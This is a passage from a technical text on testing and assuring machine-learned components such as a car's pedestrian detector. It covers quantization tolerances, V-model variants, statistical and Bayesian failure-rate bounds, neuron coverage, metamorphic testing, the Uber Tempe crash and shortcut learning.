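The designers of the weight model allowed a maximum error of 1.0. The trained model's maximum error was 0.55, which left a margin of about 0.44. Other measures left much smaller margins, the smallest being for R², the share of the variation in the true values that a model accounts for. The designers required an R² of at least 0.83 and the trained model achieved 0.841, so the team calculated that each of the target model's answers could differ from the trained model's by at most 0.008. The limit for the load model was 0.015.

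The team then ran the models in several number formats on an ordinary server, and in 32-bit format on the T1042, a processor for embedded systems. The table gives the largest difference from the trained model and the team's verdict.

| Number format | Computer | Weight model (limit 0.008) | Load model (limit 0.015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | Server | 0.0000007, pass | 0.0000003, pass |
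| 32-bit floating point | T1042 | 0.0000007, pass | 0.0000007, pass |
| 16-bit floating point | Server | 0.003, pass | 0.002, pass |
| 16-bit "bfloat", with fewer digits and a wider range | Server | 0.02, fail | 0.01, fail |
| 16-bit integer | Server | 0.0004, pass | 0.002, pass |
| 14-bit integer | Server | 0.002, pass | 0.01, fail |
| 12-bit integer | Server | 0.02, fail | 0.03, fail |
| 10-bit integer | Server | 0.03, fail | 0.1, fail |

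The 32-bit versions on the embedded processor pass by a wide margin. The results near the limits are less certain. Two versions of the load model count as failures even though their printed difference of 0.01 is below the limit of 0.015.

The limit for R² also has a weakness. The team's formula for how much the squared error can grow uses the trained model's average signed error, in which an error of +1 cancels one of −1. But rounding differences can push both errors further from zero, and the resulting increases in squared error add up. A bound that allows for this has to use the average size of the errors, which is 0.053 for the weight model, compared with an average signed error of 0.017. This lowers the limit from 0.008 to roughly 0.003. The 32-bit versions still pass easily, but the 16-bit floating-point version becomes borderline.

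The comparison also covers only the inputs the team ran. Valot and colleagues leave a proof of the limit to future research, and note that the test set may not be sufficient or appropriate for verifying an implementation. Both models calculate numbers from aircraft data, a simpler task than finding people in images. The researchers derive a formula for detectors that shifts the corners of each rectangle in the worst direction, but they didn't test it on a detector.

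The town car also needs this kind of check. Suppose its software reports a pedestrian when the detector's confidence is at least 0.50, and the car's processor uses short integers to save time. The trained model may detect a person with a confidence of 0.51 on the server but 0.49 in the car, where the software would then not report that person. The 6.2 percent miss rate measured on the server is evidence about the car only if the engineers show that such cases are rare enough, or repeat the test on the car's processor.

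### The status of the aviation guidance

The two standards bodies formed their joint committee in 2019. EUROCAE had planned to publish ED-324 by 31 December 2025. In its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), it invited comments on the draft from 1 August to mid-September 2025. By then the committee had moved publication to June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for the US aviation regulator. In June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development. EUROCAE's target for two companion documents is June 2027. One gives supporting information, and the other covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

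The draft covers only models that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze. It also covers only functions whose failure would have "minor" or "major" effects, which excludes the two most severe classes in aviation, "hazardous" and "catastrophic". If published in this form, it would give no route to approval for a learned component whose failure could bring down an aircraft.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has its own W-shaped process, and a research project has proposed practical steps for carrying it out. EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025. AVweb reported in September 2026, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that EASA had not yet responded to the public comments on them.

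### A V organised around data

The W-shaped process separates the training computer from the target computer. *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) proposes an "iterative data-based V-model" that instead separates simulated data from real data.

On the left side of the V, engineers narrow the operating domain of the whole system to that of the single function, then translate this into a description of the data the function will need. Ullrich and colleagues make this translation a separate stage because system experts hand over to AI experts at this point, and the two groups use different terms, so part of the meaning may be lost. The developers derive one plan for the model's architecture and another for the data from this description. They generate simulated examples and build the system at the tip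 of the V.

The right side has five stages of evaluation. The system first runs on simulated examples kept out of training. The developers then adapt it with real data and evaluate it on real examples they held back. Next it runs silently in the real world. In the town car, the detector would receive live images but have no control over the brakes. After that it controls the car on a proving ground, and finally in larger trials on the road. If the developers find a deficiency in operation, they go back to the operating domain and start another round.

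Because the detector is adapted with real data, training no longer happens only at the tip of the V. Adapting a learned detector normally changes its weights, so the results on simulated examples apply to an earlier version. The detector therefore has to be evaluated again on real examples, and Ullrich and colleagues suggest using the same measures and acceptance criteria for both evaluations.

They also explain how to trace a failure back to its source. Suppose the town car repeatedly misses children on scooters. If the data plan includes scooters but the data set contains none, the developers made the mistake when producing the data. If the data description covers scooters but the plan leaves them out, the plan needs correcting. If the description doesn't mention scooters either, the developers must revise it and repeat all the stages below it. In the classical V, developers trace a failed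 test to the level on the opposite side, and this procedure applies the same approach to data.

There is little evidence for this model. Ullrich and colleagues sketch how it might apply to automated driving on motorways, but they call this an academic illustration, not a practical example. They also leave the safety argument to the user, so following all the stages does not by itself make a system safe.

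### Whether machine learning breaks the V-model

The W and the data-based V both assume that the V-model is worth extending. The safety engineer Philip Koopman argues that machine learning, being probabilistic rather than rigorous, breaks the V-model. Shaw cites him to support her claim that a statistical foundation cannot give the hard assurances that safety engineering needs. She describes the V as a chain of rigorous checks between levels, often with several suppliers who depend on precise specifications from one another.

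Safety engineers have long worked with probability, so probability alone can't be what breaks the chain. Delseny and colleagues cite the rule that a large transport aircraft may not lose a highly critical function, such as flight control, more than once in a billion hours. A trained detector's weights are fixed, so the same image normally gives the same rectangles on the same computer. The uncertainty is about what the detector will output for images that nobody has tried yet.

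Koopman's argument is stronger when applied to what a supplier can promise a carmaker. A supplier of braking software can promise that the software will send a brake command whenever the calculated time to collision falls below 2 seconds, and the carmaker can rely on this in every situation. A supplier of detectors can promise a miss rate of at most 7 percent. One detector might meet that limit with misses scattered over all pedestrians, and another while missing most children after dark. Both would pass the same component test, but the second would make a much more dangerous car. The carmaker therefore can't infer from the component requirement that the system requirement will hold, which is the inference that traditionally connects the levels on the right side of the V.

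Shaw's argument is mainly about generative AI, which produces text or program code and which people use for a huge variety of tasks. A pedestrian detector is easier to measure because it has one task and a stated operating domain, but her remedy could suit it too. She proposes replacing the fixed specification with a list of "credentials", each giving a property, a value, the degree of confidence in that value and its source. For the town car, one entry would record the required 7 percent, another the 6.2 percent from the component test, and a third a less certain figure from trial drives. Engineers could then see where the estimates disagree. Shaw presents this as a framework and reports no trial of it on a project.

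Wu interviewed eleven developers and machine-learning scientists at software companies, who found the V-model's clear boundaries useful but talked mostly about problems of collaboration. The propositions Wu drew from the interviews include that data should count as a separate component, with its own requirements and validation, and that tests at every level should have named owners. Wu also saw drawbacks, such as having to update all the related documents after each change in an experimental project, and knew of no organisation that had adopted the V-model for machine learning.

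The interviews therefore do not refute Koopman, and his argument does not make the V-model's division of work less useful. A team can use the V-model to decide who tests the complete car and still be unable to predict from the detector's score whether the car will stop. The National Academies' position is compatible with both. They write that the V-model needs changing, but they keep its sequence of requirements, implementation and verification. For the town car, this means keeping the four levels of testing and not using a good component score as a reason to shorten the higher-level tests.

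## What a test of the trained model can show

In its component test, the town car's detector missed 124 of 2,000 pedestrians, or 6.2 percent, which is within the 7 percent its requirement allows. But the requirement covers every pedestrian the car will meet within 50 metres, and the 2,000 are only a sample. Another 2,000 from the same streets would have given a slightly different figure. The test therefore estimates the true miss rate, and how good the estimate is depends on how many pedestrians the engineers used and how they chose them.

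### An error rate from a sample

One way to judge the 6.2 percent is to ask how often a borderline detector would do as well by luck. If the true miss rate is exactly 7 percent and the 2,000 results are independent of one another, the measured rate varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of

√(0.07 × 0.93 / 2000) ≈ 0.0057

or 0.57 percentage points. The measured 6.2 percent lies 1.4 standard deviations below 7 percent, and a borderline detector would score that well about one time in twelve. Engineers who ask for 95 percent confidence accept at most one time in twenty, so this test narrowly fails to show that the detector meets its requirement. The same 6.2 percent measured on about 2,800 pedestrians would have been enough.

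The difference matters because a rule that accepts any score below 7 percent also lets bad detectors through. A detector with a true miss rate of 7.5 percent has about a one-in-five chance of passing. If the developers retrain it five times without improving it, and test each version on 2,000 fresh pedestrians, the chance that at least one version passes is about two in three. Using fresh photographs removes the bias from choosing the best version on old ones, but a team that keeps trying can still pass by luck. The engineers can guard against this by setting the confidence level in advance and counting every attempt.

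### When a test finds no failures

Suppose the engineers also want to know how often the detector reports a pedestrian where there is none. They run it on 3,000 images of streets without people, and it makes no false reports. The measured error rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher.

If the detector makes a false report with probability p on each image, and the images are independent, the probability of a clean result on n images is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent bound is the value of p at which this probability has fallen to 5 percent:

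(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 3,000 clean images the bound is about 0.1 percent. At ten images a second the detector processes 36,000 images an hour, so the clean result does not rule out 36 false reports an hour.

The bound means that a detector with a true rate above 0.1 percent would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing, not that the true rate has a 95 percent chance of being below 0.1 percent.

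Independence matters even more. Suppose the 3,000 images come from 30 encounters with objects that resemble people, such as shop-window mannequins and parked motorcycles, with 100 images of each. Correct answers tend to cluster from one image to the next, just as misses do. If all 100 images of an encounter always give the same result, the engineers have run 30 trials, and the bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

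or 9.5 percent, almost a hundred times higher. Real recordings usually fall somewhere in between. A common approximation divides the number of images by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images per encounter and ρ is the correlation between the results for two of them. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the 3,000 images to the equivalent of about 275, with a bound of 1.1 percent. Filming more encounters therefore helps much more than taking more images of each.

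### Very low failure rates

By the same formula, engineers need about 3 billion hours without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, a failure rate required in aviation. A single copy of the system would have to run for about 342,000 years.

The target is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that meeting it still leaves about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft also has several systems that must meet the target.

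In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a program that receives ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in a ten-hour flight. To keep the probability of failure over the whole flight to one in a billion, the probability of failure for each input must be below about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. They calculate that if a program just meets this target, engineers would wait an average of over 1.1 million years to see one failure when testing a single copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

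Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that rarely receive an input but that engineers can test quickly, because these need far less testing time. If a system receives one input a day in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 1.3 years. With one input a month, it takes 16 days. The exception doesn't help a pedestrian detector, which receives an input ten times a second. Servers can process recorded images much faster than a car films them, but someone still has to film the images and label them correctly.

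Another approach is to correct the fault behind each failure as testing reveals it, and predict from the trend how reliable the product will become. Littlewood and Strigini applied such a model to a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They explain that the faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first, so each later correction takes more testing and removes less risk. They also warn that a correction can introduce a new fault. This matters particularly for a learned component, because retraining can change every weight.

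*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the same no-failure formula to cars, with miles in place of images. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Estimating their death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so the no-failure formula requires just under 4 million miles without one.

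*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites two other estimates, 30 billion miles from Mobileye for a 99.9 percent improvement on human drivers and 5 billion from Volvo for a 50 percent improvement. It objects that the models behind them, like RAND's, use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This objection does not apply to Kalra and Paddock's estimate of 275 million miles, which they calculated without that distribution. It also matters little for their estimate of 8.8 billion miles, which assumes 96 deaths, because they consider the normal approximation suitable above 30.

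Derek Jones raised a more practical objection in an email discussion in December 2025. He asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars, when 100,000 cars driven for an hour on 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to justify mass operation before it begins. Driving 100,000 cars on public roads can show whether a model has been safe enough, but only after the public has been exposed to the risk.

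According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating the software aspects of systems at its strictest safety level, but states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Adding evidence from before the test

All these calculations leave out what was known about the product before the test. In practice, engineers have already reviewed the design, analysed parts of it and run it in a simulator. Bayesian statistics can take this evidence into account. An assessor first states how probable the different failure rates are (the prior), then updates these probabilities with the test results.

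Littlewood and Strigini used this approach in 1993 and still reached a pessimistic conclusion. If an assessor starts in a particular kind of complete ignorance and the system runs for t hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is one half. An assessor needs strong prior evidence to claim much more than this. In their example, an assessor who claims a median time to failure of a million hours after a thousand-hour test must essentially have believed that figure before the test.

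Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, answered Kalra and Paddock with a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor needs to make only one statement, such as "I am 90 percent sure that the rate is at or below our engineering goal", instead of assigning a probability to every possible failure rate. A theorem then gives the least favourable prior consistent with this statement. For a test without failures, this prior puts 90 percent of the probability exactly at the goal and the other 10 percent at the claimed limit, where a failure-free test provides the least evidence against it.

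If θ is the prior confidence, ε the goal, p the limit to be shown and n the number of clean miles, the confidence after the test is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ ]

Zhao and colleagues set a goal of being a hundred times safer than human drivers and asked when an assessor could claim with 95 percent confidence that the cars were at least as safe as humans. With a prior confidence of 90 percent, the assessor needs 69 million clean miles, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. After 69 million miles, (1 − p)ⁿ has fallen to 0.47 while (1 − ε)ⁿ is still 0.99, so the formula gives 0.893 / (0.893 + 0.047), or 95 percent. With a prior confidence of 10 percent, the assessor needs 476 million miles. No number of clean miles supports a limit below the goal itself, because the assessor's statement gives no information about lower rates.

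Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the lowest chance that a system will keep working. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure that a system fails on at most one in 10,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion when the system has to act. After 3,000 demands without a failure, their formula gives at least a 72 percent chance that the system will handle the next 3,000 too. An assessor who started from complete ignorance, in Littlewood and Strigini's sense, could claim 50 percent.

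Whether these savings are real depends on where the 90 percent comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from safety subsystems simple enough to verify by conventional means, such as one that only brings the car to a safe stop. A good record from earlier projects that used the same development method is weaker support. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a method has succeeded in all n earlier projects, an assessor who started in ignorance should expect the next project to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90 percent therefore takes eight earlier successes. Each success would be a vehicle that kills at most one person in about 9 billion miles, and showing this for a single vehicle by fatality-free driving alone would take about 27 billion miles.

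Strigini still considers the Bayesian calculation more realistic than Kalra and Paddock's, because any developer would take precautions that give some confidence in a car before it is driven. He accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove. A clean road test can therefore strengthen a good safety argument for the town car, but it can't replace one.

### What the calculations assume

The no-failure formula and its Bayesian versions assume that the product and its operating conditions stay the same. Zhao and colleagues also calculated what happens when the product changes. Suppose version A has completed its 69 million clean miles and the developers replace it with version B. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, all of A's miles count for B. If the assessor is only 99 percent sure, B needs about 19 million clean miles of its own. If the assessor is 80 percent sure, B needs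 about 170 million. That is more than A needed, because the assessor's belief that the engineering goal was met applied directly to A but applies to B only through the comparison with A. The same calculation applies when a detector is retrained or an unchanged car moves to another city.

The formulas also require the test results to be independent, but results on images from a single encounter rarely are. Salako and Muhammad describe earlier work with a model that allows successive results to be correlated. They report that even small departures from independence could significantly affect what an assessor may claim.

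The test images must resemble those the car will meet, and in the same proportions. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program can be much less reliable for one user than for another, and that nobody could yet predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another. The problem is worse for learned components. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns test teams that generalising from particular tests is difficult, partly because a model's output can change after a small change in the input and depends in complex ways on the training data.

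Finally, the labels must be correct, which reviewers can check, and the developers must not have used the test images to choose or tune the model. The formulas can't reveal a violation of these conditions, because a test set with the wrong labels or the wrong streets gives a bound that looks just as precise.

### Results for each scenario

The engineers also group the 2,000 pedestrians by light and weather, because the average miss rate can be low even when the rate in rare conditions is high. The last column gives the 95 percent confidence interval for each miss rate.

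| Scenario | Pedestrians | Missed | Miss rate | Compatible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, daylight | 1,400 | 63 | 4.5% | 3.5–5.7% |
| Dry, night | 400 | 32 | 8.0% | 5.7–11.1% |
| Rain, daylight | 150 | 17 | 11.3% | 7.2–17.4% |
| Rain, night | 50 | 12 | 24.0% | 14.3–37.4% |
| All | 2,000 | 124 | 6.2% | 5.2–7.3% |

The detector performs worst on rainy nights, and the engineers also know least about its performance then, because only 50 pedestrians in the test set appear in those conditions. Most additional photographs chosen at random would be from dry days, so the engineers have to collect images of rainy nights specifically to learn more.

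The overall miss rate also depends on the mix of scenarios. If p is the miss rate in a scenario and w is the share of pedestrians who appear in it, the overall rate is the sum of w × p over all scenarios. In a wet November, dry days and dry nights might each account for 35 percent of pedestrians, and rainy days and rainy nights for 15 percent each. The same detector would then miss 9.7 percent of pedestrians, even though its learned weights and its miss rate in each scenario had not changed.

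However, the number of scenarios soon becomes unmanageable. If the engineers distinguish ten features, such as distance, clothing and street lighting, with four possible values each, there are more than a million combinations. Testers of conventional software often settle for covering every pair of values at least once, which would take only a few dozen combinations here. This reveals faults that depend on two features, such as a dark coat at night, but can miss a fault that also requires rain. Testing one image per combination also doesn't give a miss rate.

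### Code coverage and neuron coverage

Testers of conventional software can also judge whether they have tested enough by measuring how much of the code the tests have run. The aviation standard DO-178C requires more of this structural coverage when a failure would have worse consequences. For the most critical software, the tests must make every decision in the program, and every condition within a decision, both true and false, and show that each condition can change the decision on its own.

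Suppose the town car's software brakes if the time to collision is below 2 seconds and the detector's confidence is at least 0.50. Three tests are enough for this decision: one where both conditions are true and the car brakes, and two where a different condition is false each time and the car doesn't brake. Under DO-178C, engineers derive the tests from the requirements and then measure coverage. If the tests never run some of the code, the engineers may have forgotten a test or a requirement, or the code may serve no purpose.

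The code of a neural network contains few decisions for branch coverage to measure. Most of it multiplies and adds numbers in loops that run the same way for every image. One common decision is in the activation function of the artificial neurons, the small units that make up the network. Many networks use a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. A single image sends millions of numbers through this function, some negative and some positive, so one image covers both outcomes. The code that drops surplus rectangles contains a few more decisions, which an image of a crowded crossing and one of an empty street would probably cover. The engineers could reach full coverage without testing the detector on a child, at night or in rain, because no decision in the code depends explicitly on any of these. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore,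 Calinescu and Paterson, 2019), a survey of ways to gain confidence in learned components, concludes that high branch coverage of such code reveals little, if anything, about how the trained network behaves.

Researchers have therefore tried to measure coverage of the neurons instead. In its simplest form, neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input:

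neuron coverage = neurons activated at least once / all neurons

Pei, Cao and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* (2017) and applied it to fifteen networks trained on five data sets. Ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to run all of a network's code, yet they activated no more than about a third of its neurons. Neuron coverage can therefore differ between test sets that have the same code coverage. The researchers also built a tool that alters images both to activate more neurons and to make similar networks give different outputs. The tool found thousands of wrong outputs, but because it searched for these differences as well as for coverage, its success doesn't show that the coverage helped.

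Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues examined this more directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They took existing algorithms for finding inputs that mislead a network and added a term that rewards activating more neurons. The test sets with higher coverage should have been better if coverage were a good guide, but they revealed fewer defects, contained less natural images and skewed the networks' outputs towards some answers.

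*Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization and Active Learning* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) compared ways to order test inputs to find a model's mistakes early, using eight test data sets and 32,200 trained models. Methods based on neuron coverage did worse than starting with the inputs on which the model was least confident. The comparison did not address when to stop testing, but it weakens the idea that unusual neuron activity is a good sign of a mistake.

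The results are probably poor because neuron coverage depends on which neurons respond, regardless of whether the output is right. It also treats neurons one at a time, whereas what a network recognises depends on many neurons acting together. Finer measures divide each neuron's range of outputs into sections or cover combinations of neurons, but Ashmore and colleagues note that high coverage then generally cannot be achieved for large models. They also found no demonstrated benefit from any particular level of coverage, and so no basis for setting a minimum. For the town car, low neuron coverage could be a reason to look for missing kinds of images, but high coverage would not justify ending the tests.

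### Tests without a known right answer

A test needs a test oracle, which is a way to determine the right output. For the braking software, the oracle is a short calculation from the requirement. For the detector, it is usually a human labeller. An hour of driving produces 36,000 images, and at ten seconds an image, labelling them would take 100 hours. Most recorded images therefore have no label, so engineers cannot directly count the detector's mistakes on them.

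Metamorphic testing avoids part of this problem by comparing two outputs of the same model. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, or none. If the tester replaces the shop front behind a pedestrian with a brick wall, the rectangle around the pedestrian should stay where it is. If the tester mirrors the image, the rectangle should move to the mirrored position. A large difference from the expected result shows that at least one of the two outputs is wrong, even if nobody has labelled either image.

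Ashmore and colleagues describe two tools that do this for automated driving. DeepTest adds realistic fog or lens distortion to road images and checks whether the model still gives the same answer. DeepRoad works similarly but uses a second neural network to generate the altered images. Ashmore and colleagues prefer such changes to purely mathematical ones because engineers learn more from how a car responds to weather than from how it responds to image contrast.

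The comparison doesn't reveal errors that the detector makes consistently. If the detector misses a child in front of the shop and misses the same child in front of the wall, the two outputs agree and the test passes. The rule can also be wrong. Light fog shouldn't change the output, but fog thick enough to hide the pedestrian should, so someone has to decide how much fog the rule allows.

*DeepXplore* used other networks as a substitute oracle. If three detectors find a pedestrian in an image and a fourth does not, a person checks that image, and can skip those on which all four agree. This saves a great deal of labelling, but it misses the errors that all the detectors share, as they might with a pedestrian in a dark coat at night. Littlewood and Strigini described the same weakness in programs written by separate teams. Some inputs are harder for any version, so if one version fails on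 an input, the next is more likely to fail on it too.

In adversarial testing, a program searches for inputs that make the model fail. It may start with an image in which the detector finds the pedestrian, calculate which tiny change to each pixel would lower the detector's confidence most, make those changes and repeat. The oracle is again the original answer, because the changes are too small for a person to notice and the pedestrian is still there.

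When such a search succeeds, the engineers know that a fault exists but not how often it will matter, since ordinary streets may never produce that pattern of pixels. If the search finds nothing, another might still find a failure, and only a mathematical proof can rule out failures for every image within a given distance of the original. A search can also be restricted to realistic changes, such as moving a parked car or lowering the sun. Ashmore and colleagues describe a method that does this and then uses the specification of the whole system to check whether a wrong output would cause the system to fail. For the town car, missing a pedestrian on the far pavement would matter less than missing one in front of the bumper.

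Failures found this way are more useful if engineers record the circumstances of each one. In an example from Ashmore and colleagues, a table of failures showed that a model overlooked white cars driving away on forest roads. Developers can use such a finding to decide which images to collect next.

### Separate test sets for separate purposes

The photographs that give the best estimate of the miss rate are a poor choice for finding rare faults, because most of them show ordinary pedestrians on dry days. A collection of difficult cases is better for finding those faults but gives a poor estimate of the miss rate. *Testing Deep Learning-based Visual Perception for Automated Driving*, a talk by the Bosch engineer Heinzemann, concludes that such perception systems need several diverse test sets with specific purposes.

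For the town car, these might look as follows.

| Test set | Purpose | Limit on its use |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of encounters in the operating domain | Estimate the miss rate and its uncertainty | Few examples of rare conditions |
| Equal numbers from each scenario | Compare dry days with rainy nights | Its plain average is not the miss rate in town |
| Known difficult cases, including earlier failures | Check that retraining has not brought old faults back | Developers come to know it and may tune to it |
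| Images with altered backgrounds, weather or lighting | Find inconsistent answers without new labels | Misses consistent mistakes |
| Images from an adversarial search | Find weaknesses that sampling would rarely reach | Gives no failure rate |

The engineers should report the results of each test separately. If they added 500 adversarial images to the 2,000 ordinary pedestrians and reported a single miss rate, it would depend mainly on how many adversarial images they included. Adding thousands of easy images would artificially lower it. Only the random sample gives a direct estimate for the 7 percent requirement. The engineers can also get an estimate from the scenario results, but only after weighting them by how often each scenario occurs in the town.

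## Faults that a passed test does not reveal

Suppose the town car's engineers enlarge their random sample to 3,000 pedestrians, and the detector misses 186 of them. The miss rate is still 6.2 percent, but the larger sample shows with 95 percent confidence that the detector meets its 7 percent requirement. The labels are correct and the developers never used the photographs for tuning, so the detector has passed its component test. The car can still be unsafe because of mistakes made before or during training, or in how the rest of the car uses the detector's output.

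### A missing requirement

If engineers overlook a situation during the steps on the left side of the V, they usually write no requirement for it, collect no data on it and derive no test from it. The component can then pass every later check even if it would fail in that situation.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* describes a death to which such a gap contributed. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an automated driving system struck a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

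The system first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, tracked her until the crash, and reported no sensor or system failure. But the NTSB found that its design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The system predicted an object's path partly from a goal that it assigned to each type of object. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from the person's movement, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, which it never did in Tempe.

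| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
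| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown that she was moving across the road. NTSB attributes the wrong predictions to a combination of the misclassification, the discarded history and the lack of a crossing goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so the missing requirement was only part of the cause. NTSB also criticises the company's safety culture and its supervision of the operator in the driver's seat, who was streaming a television show on her phone. An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react.

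The Uber design also lacked a requirement to reduce the force of a collision. When the system recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second in case of a false alarm. After that, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could prevent the collision. A car that behaved exactly as this one did would have passed a test against that design. The town car has a similar gap because its requirements set no maximum impact speed.

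Uber's test vehicles had travelled the route about 50,000 times, and operators reported that they occasionally met people crossing between intersections. The company even trained its operators for such encounters, but the system's design still did not provide for them. After the crash, Uber changed the system so that it could predict these crossings, keep an object's history when the classification changed, and brake to soften an impact. Fortune (2019) reports Uber's estimate that the new software would have begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. That estimate concerns a case Uber's engineers already knew about, so it gives little evidence about other situations they may have overlooked.

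This kind of fault arises near the top of the V's left side, where engineers describe the operating domain and write the system requirements.

### A gap shared by the training and test data

Suppose the requirements are right, but all the town car's recording drives were in summer between nine and five. None of the photographs show a pedestrian against a low sun, although the car will also drive on winter afternoons. The developers divide the photographs at random into training and test data. Both sets therefore lack this condition, so the detector can pass the test without having learned to handle it.

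Suppose 3 percent of pedestrians appear against a low sun and the detector misses 60 percent of them. The true miss rate is then 0.97 × 6.2 + 0.03 × 60, or 7.8 percent, and the detector fails its requirement. A million more photographs from the same summer drives would only give a more precise estimate of the 6.2 percent. The engineers' table of results by scenario doesn't show the problem either, because it has no row for low sun.

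Careful data collection can leave dangerous situations out of the data. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence, 2022), a survey of deployed systems, describes this problem for systems that learn by trial and error. Developers can't let such a system try dangerous actions in the real world, so their data cover few of the possible situations, and the system does not learn to recognise an unsafe one. Something similar can happen with the town car. Good test drivers brake early, so hardly any photographs show a pedestrian five metres in front of a moving car.

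According to the National Academies, medical imaging often suffers from this kind of mismatch. Developers train a system on patients at a university hospital, and another hospital then uses it for a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas. Testing the system on held-out patients from the university hospital would not reveal the problem. The National Academies also give the example of a robot whose success at grasping objects fell drastically when the scene or the shape of its gripper changed. These examples show that the fault occurs, but not how much performance is usually lost.

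One way to look for gaps is to divide the operating domain into many small areas and count the examples in each. *Towards the Quantitative Verification of Deep Learning for Safe Perception* (Schleiß, Hagiwara and colleagues, 2022) uses such a division to distribute test effort by risk, because complete coverage is not feasible. This method would show the town car's engineers that they had no examples with low sun, but only if someone had listed the height of the sun as a feature. The fault arises just above the tip of the V, when the team describes and collects the data, or higher up if the description of the operating domain is incomplete.

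### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A detector can learn the wrong features even from a data set that covers every condition. Training lowers the loss by using whatever features predict the labels, including ones the developers did not intend. Researchers call reliance on such unintended features shortcut learning. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that used snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Such a system also does well on held-out photographs if the bears in them stand in snow.

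*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2019 finding by Winkler and colleagues that a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied strongly on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the marks around lesions they considered cancerous, so the ink reflected their judgement. In real use, the network is supposed to help with the diagnosis before anyone has drawn a mark.

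In that case the shortcut improves performance on the data, so a model that makes the best possible use of the data will use the ink, and retraining on the same images will tend to produce the same fault. D'Amour and colleagues were mainly interested in a different problem, in which a good model and a bad one both fit the data and have similar held-out scores. They call a training process underspecified if it can return many models with about the same held-out performance.

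A toy detector shows how this can happen. Let s be 1 if an image contains the shape of a person and 0 otherwise, and let z be 1 if it contains the stripes of a zebra crossing. The detector calculates

a·s + b·z

and reports a pedestrian if the result is at least 0.5. Suppose every pedestrian in the data is on a zebra crossing, and no image shows an empty one. Then s and z are always equal, and training can only make the sum of a and b equal to 1. Because the two features always occur together, each step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays as it was at the start. If training starts from a = 0.6 and b = −0.2, it ends at 0.9 and 0.1. If it starts from a = −0.2 and b = 0.6, it ends at 0.1 and 0.9.

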